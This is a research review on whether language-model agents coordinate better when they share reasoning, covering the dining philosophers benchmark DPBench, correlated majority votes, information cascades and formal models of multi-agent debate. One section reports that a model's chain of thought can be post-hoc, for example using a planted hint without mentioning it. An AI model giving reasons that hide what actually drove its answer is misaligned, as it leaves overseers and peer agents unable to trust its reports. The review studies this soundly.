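# Does sharing their reasoning help language-model agents coordinate?

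## What agents exchange and what counts as coordination

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of language models, often copies of a single model, that work on a task together and can send one another text. Developers use such groups to write software, search the web and answer hard questions, and often let the members read one another's plans, answers and reasoning before any of them acts. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers problem from computer science, in which philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. The paper includes an excerpt from a run in which three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 privately reasoned in nearly the same way that both forks were free and a consistent order was sensible, so they should take the right-hand fork first. Each copy then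 held one fork and waited for a neighbour's, a state called deadlock.

The copies in that run had no way to send messages. Had each of them read "I will follow a consistent order" from both neighbours beforehand, the sentence would only have confirmed what each had already decided. "Right hand first" is a consistent order, but it causes deadlock because every copy makes the same move. If the tools are instead numbered 1 to 3 and each copy starts with the lower-numbered of its two, two copies reach for tool 1 and only one gets it, while the third copy takes tool 2. Tool 3 is still free for a copy that already holds one tool, so work can begin. The announcement would be worded the same under either order, but it helps under the second because the rule gives different moves to copies in otherwise identical positions, which is known as symmetry breaking.

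### Agents, messages and timing

An agent is a language model that receives observations or messages and chooses answers or actions. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop. The agent keeps a history *h* of what it has done and seen. The model reads the history, writes reasoning and picks an action, *α* = *π*(*h*), where *π* is the agent's way of deciding. The environment returns an observation *o*, and the agent adds the pair (*α*, *o*) to its history before the loop repeats. A message from another agent is more text for the model to read before it decides.

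A model's chain of thought is the step-by-step text it writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is missing, calculates it as 13 cm using Pythagoras' theorem, adds the three lengths and answers 30 cm. A rationale consists only of the written reasons that an agent sends to other agents with its answer. The agent may copy its chain of thought into the rationale, shorten it, or write something new.

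In a broadcast, every agent's message goes to every other agent. With *n* agents, that makes *n*(*n* − 1) deliveries, or 6 for a group of three and 90 for a group of ten. This is one reason some designs route all messages through a single coordinating agent. In a round, all agents send messages and then read what the others sent. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) sets up multi-agent debate in rounds. Three copies of a model answer a question alone in round 0. In each later round, every copy reads the question, its own last response and the other two copies' responses, and then answers again.

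Agents can act sequentially, with each seeing what the earlier ones have done, or simultaneously, with all of them deciding from the same snapshot and having to predict what the others will do. At the table of tools, sequential action partly separates the copies even without messages, because an agent can see that a tool has gone. Simultaneous action doesn't help in this way, and it makes the timing of messages matter. If an agent sends a message together with its move, its neighbours read the message after they have moved too. Messages can affect that move only if the agents exchange them beforehand, in one or more rounds of discussion.

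### What the others get to see

Researchers use "sharing reasoning" for quite different amounts of disclosure. The table orders them from least to most.

| What peers receive | Example | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Past actions | The tool on the left has gone | What the agent will do next |
| Answers | "The perimeter is 30 cm" | Any grounds for the answer |
| Stated plans | "I will take my right-hand tool first" | Any assurance that the act will follow |
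| Rationales | "30 cm, because the third side is 13 cm" | Whatever the sender left out |
| Full chains of thought | All the working, false starts included | Computation that never became text |

The order is rough, since a detailed plan can tell peers more than a one-line rationale. A plan, unlike a past action, is only the sender's forecast of its own behavior, so Hasan and BusiReddyGari score how often an agent's announced move matches the move it makes. Agents usually send answers and rationales together, so measuring what the rationales add requires separating them. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this by putting the same agent, with the same first answer, through three parallel conditions: seeing nothing from its peers, seeing only their answers, and seeing their answers with the reasoning.

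Agents seldom share their full chains of thought. In DPBench, each agent fills in separate fields for its thinking, message and action, and only the message reaches its neighbours. Commercial providers withhold the raw text even from their customers. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, offers either a summary written by a different model or no text, and no setting returns the original. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy of providing only summaries. OpenAI makes an exception for gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how a host can pass on the raw text. The Agent2Agent protocol, a standard through which one agent hands tasks to another, treats the other agent as opaque, with no access to its memory or internal plan, according to the Agentic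 AI Foundation. *Federation over Text* (2026) likewise describes agents as usually passing on prompts or intermediate outputs, but not their full reasoning histories.

Experiments on "shared reasoning" among hosted reasoning models have almost always shared rationales or summaries rather than the full chain of thought. The distinction is less clear for older models. GPT-4o has no separate thinking phase and writes its steps in the response, so agents that receive the whole response also receive the whole chain of thought.

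### Reasons that did not produce the answer

A rationale can be persuasive, and even correct, without describing how its sender reached the answer. The mismatch may begin in the agent's own chain of thought, before it writes to anyone. Barez and colleagues imagine adding a false hint to the triangle question, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy the 32 into its last step, answer 32 cm and never mention the hint, and a reader of the steps would blame bad arithmetic. In other cases the model has settled on an answer before it writes the first step, which *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls post-hoc reasoning. Contradictory answers can reveal such cases without a planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that answer "Yes" both to "Is X > Y?" and to "Is Y > X?". If a model gives an argument each time, a bias towards "Yes" may well have influenced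 its answers more than either argument did. The mismatch can then grow when the sender shortens its chain of thought into a rationale for other agents.

How much this matters depends on how the receiver uses the text. An agent can check the arithmetic in a rationale regardless of what produced it, and Barez and colleagues still want people to use chains of thought for communication. But an agent that reads a rationale to predict the sender's next move needs the stated reasons to be the ones that determine that move. Anyone who counts rationales as separate pieces of evidence also needs the stated reasons to be the real ones, because three agents can give three different arguments for an option that all of them picked for one unstated reason, such as its place in the list.

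### Four kinds of task

Hasan and BusiReddyGari define coordination as the selection of mutually compatible actions. Kim and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which something directs which agent does what, from communication, in which agents pass messages. The value of agreement depends on the task, because compatible actions may be identical or different, and researchers also give groups of agents questions where compatibility doesn't matter.

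In a matching task, agents succeed by choosing the same option. For example, two agents might have to name the same meeting place, and any place will do as long as they both name it.

Spreading out, or anti-coordination, is the opposite task, in which agents do well if each makes a different choice, as when they divide a list of files among themselves. If three agents each choose at random among three options, they all match in 3 of the 27 possible combinations and all differ in 6. Three copies that always reason alike and see the options alike match every time and never spread out. An exchange that merely makes agents more similar therefore helps with matching but hurts spreading out. To help agents spread out, a message has to lead them to different choices, as the numbered tools did.

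When a question has a correct answer, the group's agreement doesn't determine what it is, so three agents can all answer 32 cm and all be wrong. Agreement is evidence for an answer only to the extent that the agents reached it independently. Batra and colleagues point out that this independence is lost once agents have read one another's responses. Three matching answers might then be three separate findings, or one finding that two agents copied. An increase in agreement doesn't show that the answers are improving either. Hao and colleagues sort the changes that agents make towards their peers' answers into moves from wrong to right, from right to wrong, and from one wrong answer to another, and any of these can increase agreement.

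The remaining kind of task is pooling facts that different agents hold. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes two agents who have to judge whether a customer received the right connector. There are two equally likely types, and one agent knows which type the customer ordered while the other knows which type arrived. Even with perfect reasoning, each agent puts the chance of a match at 50%. They learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, although the estimates agree, whereas exchanging the two types settles the question. Chu and Shen measure the loss as the gap between the best prediction that the messages allow and the best that the underlying facts allow. When the agents exchange only their estimates, the gap is log 2, or one bit, which is all the information needed to determine whether the connector is right.

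Sometimes agents only need to exchange their estimates. Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of having a fault, and two agents each read a separate sensor that is right 70% of the time. Both sensors indicate a fault, so both agents report 70%. If the sensors err independently, the combined odds are 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, or a probability of about 84%. The agents don't need to describe their readings because each reading is evidence about the fault by itself. A connector type, by contrast, is useless without the other one.

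Even when a format can carry the facts, the sender has to pick the relevant ones and the receiver has to use them properly. Chu and Shen call these steps selection and utilization. Selection is hard for an agent that does not know what its partner needs. If one agent holds a manual with 64 yes-or-no entries and does not know which one another agent needs, it must send enough to answer any query, roughly 64 bits. If the other agent first names the entry, the query takes 6 bits and the reply takes 1. Agreement is least trustworthy in a hidden profile, where the facts that everybody has favour a wrong option.

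Practical work combines these tasks. Coding agents have to agree on one format for the data their modules exchange (matching), edit different files (spreading out), write code that works (a correct answer) and share what they found in the parts they read (pooling). The same messages might help with one of these tasks and hinder another.

### What to compare communication with

Communication uses computation. Three agents that each answer once and then debate for three rounds produce twelve responses. If an experimenter compares them with one agent that answers once, any benefit from the eleven additional responses will look like a benefit of the discussion. A fair test needs a control that uses as much computation but in which no agent sees another's responses.

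The simplest such control is a majority vote, in which the agents answer separately and the most common answer wins. On a question with two options, three independent agents that are each right 70% of the time will, without communicating, give a correct majority with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%. If they always err on the same questions, the vote is no more accurate than a single agent. A vote with as many responses as the debate above would use twelve separate answers.

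A vote does not give agents the chance to reconsider, and agents sometimes change their answers simply because someone asks again. Batra and colleagues control for this with independent reflection. They rerun the debate on the same questions for the same number of rounds, but remove the other agents' text from each message, so each agent rereads only its own last response. Anything debate adds beyond independent reflection is probably due to the other agents' text.

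Giving agents the same number of rounds does not quite equalize computation, because an agent that reads two long rationales processes more text than one that rereads only its own. Hao and colleagues count both rounds and tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Kim and colleagues instead match the total number of working steps, so each member of a team gets fewer steps than a lone agent. The label on a control can also mislead. In Kim and colleagues' "Independent" control, the system joins the agents' outputs end to end without comparing them or taking a vote, so a team that beats this control has not been shown to do better than a majority vote.

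These controls suit questions with a correct answer. Matching and spreading out have no correct answer for a vote to find, so the natural control is the same agents with the same time to think and the message channel closed. In a pooling task that control is too weak, because agents often cannot succeed at all without one another's facts. Chu and Shen instead compare the team with a single agent that has all the facts, and with the exact probability that those facts imply.

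## Theory: why a group that reads its own reasoning can lock in an answer

A majority vote works best when agents make their mistakes on different questions. If they read one another's reasoning first, a good argument may correct some mistakes, but a bad one may lead them all to make the same mistake. Several mathematical models of this trade-off differ on whether discussion should help, mainly because they are built on different assumptions about how an agent uses a peer's message.

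### Votes that err together

The error correlation *r* between two agents is 0 if a mistake by one gives no clue about whether the other is wrong too, and 1 if they always err on the same questions. Suppose *n* voters all have the same accuracy *p*, and every pair has the same error correlation. The number of effective independent voters is then

effective voters = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives this formula from the variance of the share of voters who are right. A vote that scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the group's total score is the sum of *n* of these terms, plus a covariance of *rp*(1 − *p*) for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of voters. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the share, *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For *m* independent voters, that variance is *p*(1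 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal gives *m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Three voters are therefore worth 3 independent voters at a correlation of 0, 1.5 at 0.5, and about 1.03 at 0.95. Adding voters soon helps very little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand is worth about ten independent voters.

Ideally, the effective number would be the number of independent voters whose majority corrects errors as well as the correlated group does. Matching the variance only approximates this, and nobody can hold a vote among 1.5 voters. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) uses a simple copying model that gives the accuracy directly. With probability *r*, all the agents copy one common answer, and otherwise each answers independently. Majority accuracy is then *r* times the accuracy of one agent plus (1 − *r*)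 times the accuracy of an independent majority. Three independent agents at 70% have a right majority 78.4% of the time, so on questions with two options the model gives these results:

| Error correlation | Effective voters | Majority right | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 78.4% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 74.2% | 16.4% |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 70.4% | 28.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 30% |

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) instead uses the effective number in a bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable for groups this small. At a correlation of 0.95, the approximation gives three agents about 67%, worse than one agent alone.

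If discussion leaves three agents unanimous on every question, their vote is only as accurate as any one of them. Based on the table, each agent must then be right 78.4% of the time after discussion to match the vote they could have held before it.

Voting only helps agents that are right more than half the time. If three independent agents are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right with probability 0.064 + 0.288 = 35.2%. Three identical agents would stay at 40%, so correlation reduces the loss from voting in this case. Correlation can also be negative. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a lower limit of −1/(*n* − 1) for *n* agents with equal pairwise correlations. If three agents each fail on a different third of the questions, their correlation is −0.5 and the majority is always right.

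An average correlation between voters' errors can mislead because it doesn't show which questions they tend to get wrong. Suppose copies of a model are right 90% of the time on ordinary questions but only 20% of the time on trick questions, which make up a fifth of a test. A majority vote among very many copies gets every ordinary question right and every trick question wrong, for a score of 80%. If instead the copies are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 60% on the other half, their errors still have a correlation of 0.12, which limits them to about eight effective voters, yet a large enough vote gets nearly every question right. *Odds Law* proves in general that, as the group grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

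An experimenter can estimate the correlation by recording which questions each agent gets wrong and averaging the correlations between errors over all pairs of agents. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) did this for nine judges from seven model families and found that they were equivalent to about two independent votes.

### Answers in sequence

Even agents that start with independent evidence can all make the same mistake. *The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) connects language-model debate to 1992 work on information cascades by Banerjee and by Bikhchandani and colleagues. A cascade begins when earlier answers outweigh whatever evidence the next agent has, so copying them is rational.

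Imagine a question with two equally likely answers, A and B. Each agent has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. The agents answer one after another, and each sees the earlier answers but not the clues behind them. An agent follows its own clue if the evidence is evenly balanced. B is the right answer, but the first two clues happen to be wrong:

1. Agent 1 has a clue for A and answers A.
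2. Agent 2 also has a clue for A and answers A.
3. Agent 3 has a clue for B. The two earlier answers reveal two clues for A, so the odds on A are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, or 70%. Agent 3 answers A.
4. Agent 4 has a clue for B as well. It can work out that agent 3 would have answered A with either clue, so the third A tells it nothing. It faces the same odds as agent 3 and answers A.

Every later agent is in the same position, so even a thousand more clues for B would not change the group's answer. The first two clues are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. Otherwise they cancel out and the next two agents start afresh. A long line of agents therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 15.5%. If eleven agents instead voted on their own clues, the majority would be wrong about 7.8% of the time, and more voters would reduce this further.

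The cascade depends on agents sharing their answers but not their evidence. If agents 3 and 4 had each reported a clue for B, agent 5 would have known of two clues on each side and followed its own clue. A rationale can therefore stop a cascade, but only if it includes evidence against the answer its sender chose. If agent 3 wrote only a defence of A, later agents might mistake it for a third clue for A.

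Debate usually avoids this trap at the start, because every agent answers alone in round 0 and so shows which answer its own evidence supports. Agents that work in a sequence or join a discussion late don't have that protection.

### Averaging opinions

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model in which agents hold opinions as numbers and repeatedly average them. In each round, agent *i* replaces its opinion with a weighted average of everyone's:

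*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*)

The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is how much agent *i* trusts agent *j*, and each agent's weights add up to 1. Suppose three agents give the right answer probabilities of 90%, 40% and 20%. If everyone gives half the weight to the first agent and a quarter to each of the others, they all move to 60%. If everyone gives half the weight to the third agent instead, they all move to 42.5%. The same starting opinions can therefore lead the group to favor the right answer or reject it, depending on whom the agents trust and not on which answer is right.

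When agents use different weights, convergence takes more rounds. The group still reaches a single value if every agent can influence every other, at least indirectly, and at least one gives some weight to its own opinion. That value is a weighted average of the starting opinions. In a later version by Friedkin and Johnsen, each agent also keeps giving some weight to its own starting opinion, so some disagreement can last. In both versions, no opinion can move outside the range of the starting opinions, so the three agents above could never put more than 90% on the right answer.

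Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, tested this limit with three copies of a model in a ring, each reading one neighbour's answer. The copies ranked possible diseases for a set of symptoms, gave each a probability and revised their answers over five rounds. In 90 runs with three open-weight models, the probability of the right disease often rose above every agent's starting value, which averaging alone cannot produce. This is weak evidence by itself because chance could also produce it. Each run gives 18 probabilities for the right disease, and only three are starting values. If all 18 were random draws from one distribution, the highest would come after the start 83% of the time.

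More convincingly, they also tested the model on runs they had not used to fit it. In the model, each agent has a hidden anchor, an internal opinion that keeps pulling it whatever its neighbour writes. For Llama-3.1-70B, the anchor accounted for 44% of the variation in how opinions changed in new runs, compared with about 5% for averaging. On average, it did not improve predictions for Qwen3-32B, and for gpt-oss-20b it predicted far worse than averaging. Llama's agents therefore seem to have drawn on more than their peers' opinions, though they might have made the same changes while reconsidering alone.

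### Counting answers

Agents in a debate usually choose an answer in each round instead of averaging probabilities. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, model such agents as keeping a tally. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. The agent draws probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about probabilities, and then draws an answer from them. The overall chance of each answer equals the agent's belief in it. After reading the group's answers, the agent updates its tally:

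new weight of an answer = old weight + number of agents that gave it

The theorem requires an agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, including itself. Identical agents that all read one another meet this symmetry condition because they start with the same weights and add the same counts. Under this condition, an agent's expected belief in the right answer after a round equals its belief before the round, a property that makes the belief a martingale.

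To prove this, let *W* be an agent's total weight and *p* its belief in the right answer, so that the right answer has weight *pW*. The agent reads *m* answers and, by the symmetry condition, can expect *mp* of them to be right. Its expected new belief is therefore (*pW* + *mp*)/(*W* + *m*), which equals *p*.

For example, suppose three agents each start with a weight of 0.7 on the right answer and 0.3 on a wrong one. Each adds the three answers to its tally, which brings the total weight to 4. If all three answers are right (a 34.3% chance), belief in the right answer rises to 3.7/4, or 92.5%. It falls to 67.5% if two are right (44.1%), 42.5% if one is (18.9%) and 17.5% if none are (2.7%). The average belief across these outcomes is still 70%.

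A vote among these agents nonetheless becomes less accurate, falling from 78.4% before discussion to 74.5% after one round. The agents now share a belief based on the same three answers, so the errors in their next answers have a correlation of 3/16, and the group is equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. The theorem covers only the average agent, and the accuracy of a vote also depends on how often the agents err together.

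Early luck also tends to last, because each round's new answers make up a smaller share of an agent's total weight: three quarters after the first round, three sevenths after the second and three tenths after the third. If two of the first three answers are wrong, the agents continue from a belief of 42.5%, and nothing in the model pulls them back towards 70%.

The condition can fail when agents read different peers. Choi and colleagues give the example of three agents in a line, where the middle agent reads both of the others but they read only the middle one. Beliefs can then drift towards the neighbours' opinions, which may be worse. Mixing different agents doesn't guarantee improvement either. If they all read one another and have equal total weights, the group's combined belief in the right answer still doesn't change on average.

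The symmetry condition is less restrictive than the rule that every answer adds exactly 1 to the tally. In the model, a right answer with a flawless proof has the same effect as a wrong answer with a bad argument, so the model fits agents that exchange only answers better than agents that exchange rationales.

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B over five rounds. The copies' average accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less on medical and commonsense questions, but fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. The logic test had only 126 questions, so chance may explain part of the fall, but it looks more like a drift towards error than a martingale.

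### When one good argument outweighs the count

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, prove the opposite under different assumptions: debate beats a majority vote on the agents' first answers. In their model, agents try to infer a latent concept, the interpretation of the question that underlies a response. An agent's confidence in a concept is proportional to its prior confidence multiplied by the probabilities of the question and of each peer's response under that concept. A response therefore has more influence if it is much more likely under one concept than under the others.

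Suppose two agents say that a triangle's perimeter is 32 cm and give weak reasons, each of which favours the wrong reading of the problem by 1.5 to 1. A third says 30 cm and shows working that favours the right reading by 5 to 1. The combined odds are 5/(1.5 × 1.5), or about 2.2 to 1 for the right reading, although a vote would choose 32 cm. If the third agent's working favoured the right reading by only 2 to 1, the combined odds would be 2/2.25, which slightly favours the wrong reading.

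Hu and colleagues make several assumptions. The right concept must lead to right answers more often than any other concept does, and the question must also be more likely under it than under any other. Every agent must give every concept a nonzero probability, and responses must be independent of one another once the concept is fixed. At least one of the first responses must be a correct seed, meaning that it is more likely under the right concept than under any other.

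One step in the paper's argument is a theorem that agents do better in the next round if the responses they read include such a seed than if they don't. This holds if the other responses are the same in both cases, but not in general. Under the paper's updating rule, reading a barely convincing seed and two strongly misleading responses can do more harm than reading three slightly misleading ones.

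The independence assumption also becomes less plausible as the debate goes on. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying would violate it, and from round 1 onwards every agent has read what the others wrote. A debate can also start with no right answer for the agents to copy. Correlated errors, which weaken a vote, make this more likely too. In the copying model, three agents all start out wrong on 2.7% of questions if their errors are independent, but on 16.4% if the correlation is 0.5.

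Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, reconcile the two theorems by applying them to different cases. Debate is neutral when agents are symmetric and corrective when something, such as a correct seed, breaks the symmetry. A right answer in the group is not enough, because in the counting example at least one of the three agents starts with the right answer 97.3% of the time, yet their expected belief stays at 70%. The difference between the theorems is whether the reasons for right answers persuade readers more than the reasons for wrong ones.

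In Hu and colleagues' experiments, debate beat the vote for some models and tests and lost to it for others. On one test, groups of seven moved within two rounds towards having either all seven members right or none. This could happen because good arguments spread, or because agents copy whichever answer is ahead.

### Misconceptions that agents share

Estornell and Liu's *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024) had already used the latent-concept framework to reach a more pessimistic conclusion. It splits an agent's next response into what the agent would have written alone and a skew that comes from multiplying the likelihoods of all its peers' responses. Because each peer's response adds a factor to the product, repeated responses can outweigh the question's influence on the agent's response.

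For example, a question might favour the right concept by 10 to 1, while each peer's response favours a wrong one by 2 to 1. An agent that treats the responses as independent has odds of 10 to 8 after three of them and still prefers the right concept. After a fourth, the odds are 10 to 16 and it switches. But if all four responses come from one habit that the agents learned in training, they are closer to a single piece of evidence, and the odds should have stayed near 10 to 2.

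Estornell and Liu prove that as similar responses accumulate, the concept they share becomes the only thing that determines what an agent writes next. They also prove that when the agents are identical, the chance that another round changes the leading concept approaches zero as the group grows, so a large group of them is likely to keep its answer even if it is wrong.

Debate works worst when the agents share a misconception. Estornell and Liu define a misconception as a wrong concept that seems to explain most questions of a certain kind better than the right one does. Hu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the question always favours the right concept. When agents do share a misconception, each one leans towards the wrong answer before it reads its peers' messages, which then strengthen the mistake. Average accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more agents share the misconception.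 Adding different models may not help much, since many of them learned from similar data.

As one remedy, Estornell and Liu propose passing on only the responses that differ most from one another. This reduces the effect of repetition, but an unusual response may also be wrong.

### Evidence that agents see only once

Discussion can also lose information. Suppose a file contains one of eight equally likely readings, which is 3 bits of information. In their first responses, the agents mention only whether the reading was high or low, which is 1 bit. If they never see the file again, further discussion cannot recover the other 2 bits.

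Shin states this as a general bound. Let *E* be the evidence and *O*ᵗ all the responses in round *t*. If each round depends on the evidence only through the previous round, the process forms a chain, *E* → *O*⁰ → *O*¹ → *O*², and so on. The mutual information *I*(*E*; *O*ᵗ) measures how many bits the responses carry about the evidence. By a standard theorem, the data processing inequality,

*I*(*E*; *O*ᵗ⁺¹) ≤ *I*(*E*; *O*ᵗ)

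Shin states the bound for agents that have the same parameters, receive the evidence once, base each round only on the previous one and combine their responses symmetrically. Mixing different models may change how fast the group loses information, but it can't restore any.

The bound does not apply if the agents see the evidence again in every round. This excludes much of ordinary debate, including the experiments by Batra and colleagues and by Choi and colleagues, where the agents reread the question each round. If the question contains all the evidence, information need not decline from one round to the next. The bound matters more when one agent reads a long file and the others work from that agent's summary.

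It also doesn't limit accuracy. Checking a calculation can correct the answer without adding information about the question, and a group can forget most of a document while keeping the one fact it needs. Shin therefore distinguishes accuracy from how well the evidence supports the reasoning. On 300 scientific claims, one debate design kept 88% of the accuracy of a baseline without debate, while a score for evidential support fell by 43%.

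A summary that only removes a duplicate sentence loses no information, so Shin's claim that any vote or summary must lose information is too strong. But the result of a bare vote among *K* options contains at most log₂ *K* bits, so a yes-or-no verdict conveys at most one bit about a document of any length.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) points out that when a panel of three GPT-5.5 agents checks claims against the same text, neither discussing the text nor seeing it again can reveal a source that none of them received.

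### Predictions that an experiment can check

| Model | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated votes | At equal individual accuracy above 50%, voting helps less as errors coincide more | Near-copies gain as much from voting as independent agents do |
| Cascades | Late agents copy earlier answers against their own evidence, but stop once they can see the earlier evidence | Late agents follow their own evidence, or keep copying when all the evidence is visible |
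| DeGroot averaging | Opinions stay within their starting range | Opinions leave the range more often than under independent reflection |
| Choi and colleagues' tally | Average accuracy stays level over the rounds | Average accuracy steadily rises or falls |
| Hu and colleagues' concepts | One well-supported right answer can win over a wrong majority | Right minorities persuade no more often than wrong ones |
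| Estornell and Liu's misconceptions | Final accuracy falls as more agents share a mistaken idea | Discussion corrects the mistake even when most agents share it |
| Shin's information bound | Details missing from the first responses don't return unless agents see the evidence again | Agents recover such details more often than guessing allows |

An experimenter can distinguish the tally explanation from the latent-concept explanation by keeping the peers' answers fixed and changing only their reasons. Replacing a sound rationale with a flawed one should make no difference if agents only count answers, but should make the peers less persuasive if agents weigh responses by content. Hao and colleagues partly tested this by comparing answers alone with answers plus reasoning, but they did not vary the quality of the reasoning.

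*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses another test, which fits a straight line to the change in an agent's belief against its starting belief. The slope should be zero for a rational agent, because an agent that could predict a change in its belief should already have made that change. A positive slope means that agents tend to move further in the direction they already favoured, which the paper calls entrenchment. DeGroot averaging predicts a negative slope among agents that answer the same question, since beliefs above the average fall and those below it rise.

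He et al. found widespread entrenchment in tests that included a model debating a copy of itself. Their measure uses a separate model to score beliefs from the text, which adds noise. But random errors in the starting scores would lower the slope, so they can't explain a positive one.

Average accuracy doesn't show whether the agents fail on the same questions. Experiments also need to report wrong unanimity, the share of questions on which every agent gives the same incorrect answer, before and after the discussion.

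## Experiments on shared resources: messages and deadlock

Agents that share tools or files can block one another if they think alike, even when each agent's plan is sensible. The standard example is the dining philosophers problem, which grew out of an exam exercise that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra set in 1965 about computers competing for tape drives. In the usual version, five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors. Each philosopher needs two forks to eat but can pick up only one at a time. If all five take the fork on their right and wait for the one on their left, none of them can ever eat.

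A deadlock like this needs four conditions at once. Only one agent can use a resource at a time, agents keep what they have while they wait for more, no agent can take a resource from another, and the agents wait for each other in a circle. Designers usually prevent deadlock by removing the second or fourth condition. For example, a waiter who lets philosophers pick up forks only when both are free removes the second.

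Resource ordering, in which everyone picks up the lower-numbered of their two forks first, removes the fourth. In a closed circle of waiting, each philosopher would hold one fork and wait for a higher-numbered one, whose holder would be waiting for a higher number still. The numbers would have to rise all the way round the table and end where they began, which is impossible.

### The odds on the first move

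Suppose *N* agents reach for a fork at the same moment, and each independently picks the right-hand one with probability *p* and the left-hand one otherwise. They all pick the same side with probability

*p*ᴺ + (1 − *p*)ᴺ

For five agents at *p* = 0.5, this is 0.5⁵ + 0.5⁵, or about 6%. At *p* = 0.9 it is 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, or 59%.

| Chance of picking right | 3 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
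| 0.5 | 25% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 44% | 24% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 95% | 90% |

One agent picking the other side is enough to prevent deadlock, because two neighbours then reach for the same fork and at least one fork stays on the table. Tasks in which every agent must make a different choice are much harder for identical agents. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves that five agents choosing among five files with the same probabilities all pick different files at most 3.8% of the time.

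The formula assumes independent choices. This is reasonable for the first move, when copies of a model read equivalent prompts and sample their words separately. The danger is that the model strongly prefers one choice, so that *p* is close to 0 or 1. Independence is a less safe assumption after that, when the agents share a history. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) distinguishes independent random choices, which are safe for agents competing for limited capacity, from similar reasoning about a shared history, which pushes those agents in the same direction.

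### Breaking the symmetry

Better reasoning can't always prevent deadlock. Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that no deterministic program can guarantee that identical philosophers avoid deadlock if they start in the same state and have no central coordinator. In their proof, the philosophers take turns, each performing one small action. Because they all run the same program from the same state, their states match again after every full round. If one of them were eating at that point, all of them would be, which is impossible because neighbours share a fork.

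Identical deterministic agents that see the same things also write the same messages. Reading each other's messages therefore does not make them any less alike, however many rounds they exchange.

In Lehmann and Rabin's solution, each philosopher randomly chooses the left or right fork, waits until it is free and picks it up. If the other fork is also free, the philosopher takes it and eats. If not, the philosopher puts the first fork back and chooses again. When five philosophers do this in step, they all choose the same side, and so none can eat, 6% of the time on the first draw and 0.4% of the time on both of the first two draws. Lehmann and Rabin proved that a permanent deadlock has probability zero whatever order the philosophers act in, although one philosopher may go hungry while others eat.

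The theorem may not apply to language models, because they usually sample their words at random and their prompts usually give them different names or numbers. But a name alone may not help. Yuan and colleagues labelled two copies of a model Leader and Follower in a task where they had to take different targets without exchanging messages. With random sampling turned off, the pair never completed the task. The labels distinguished the copies but did not specify which targets each should take.

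### Language models at the table

In DPBench, Hasan and BusiReddyGari let each agent grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release or wait. An agent with both forks at the end of a step eats automatically and puts them back. If two agents reach for the same fork, the one with the lower seat number gets it. An episode lasts at most 30 steps. In the first version of the benchmark, the prompt told the agents to avoid deadlock and described it as everyone holding one fork and waiting forever.

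DPBench counts an episode as deadlocked as soon as the agents hold every fork and none of them has two. This is stricter than the textbook definition, because an agent could still release its fork on the next step. Agents that followed Lehmann and Rabin's method perfectly would recover from this state, but DPBench would still record a deadlock. It also counts an episode as deadlocked if time runs out before everyone has eaten enough.

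The table gives the results for five agents without messages. The brackets show 95% intervals, the ranges of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the results from so few episodes.

| Agents | Episodes per mode | Deadlock, simultaneous moves | Deadlock, sequential moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% (11–47) | 0% (0–16) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% (34–74) | 60% (39–78) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% (48–85) | 25% (11–47) |
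| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% (59–88) | 0% (0–11) |
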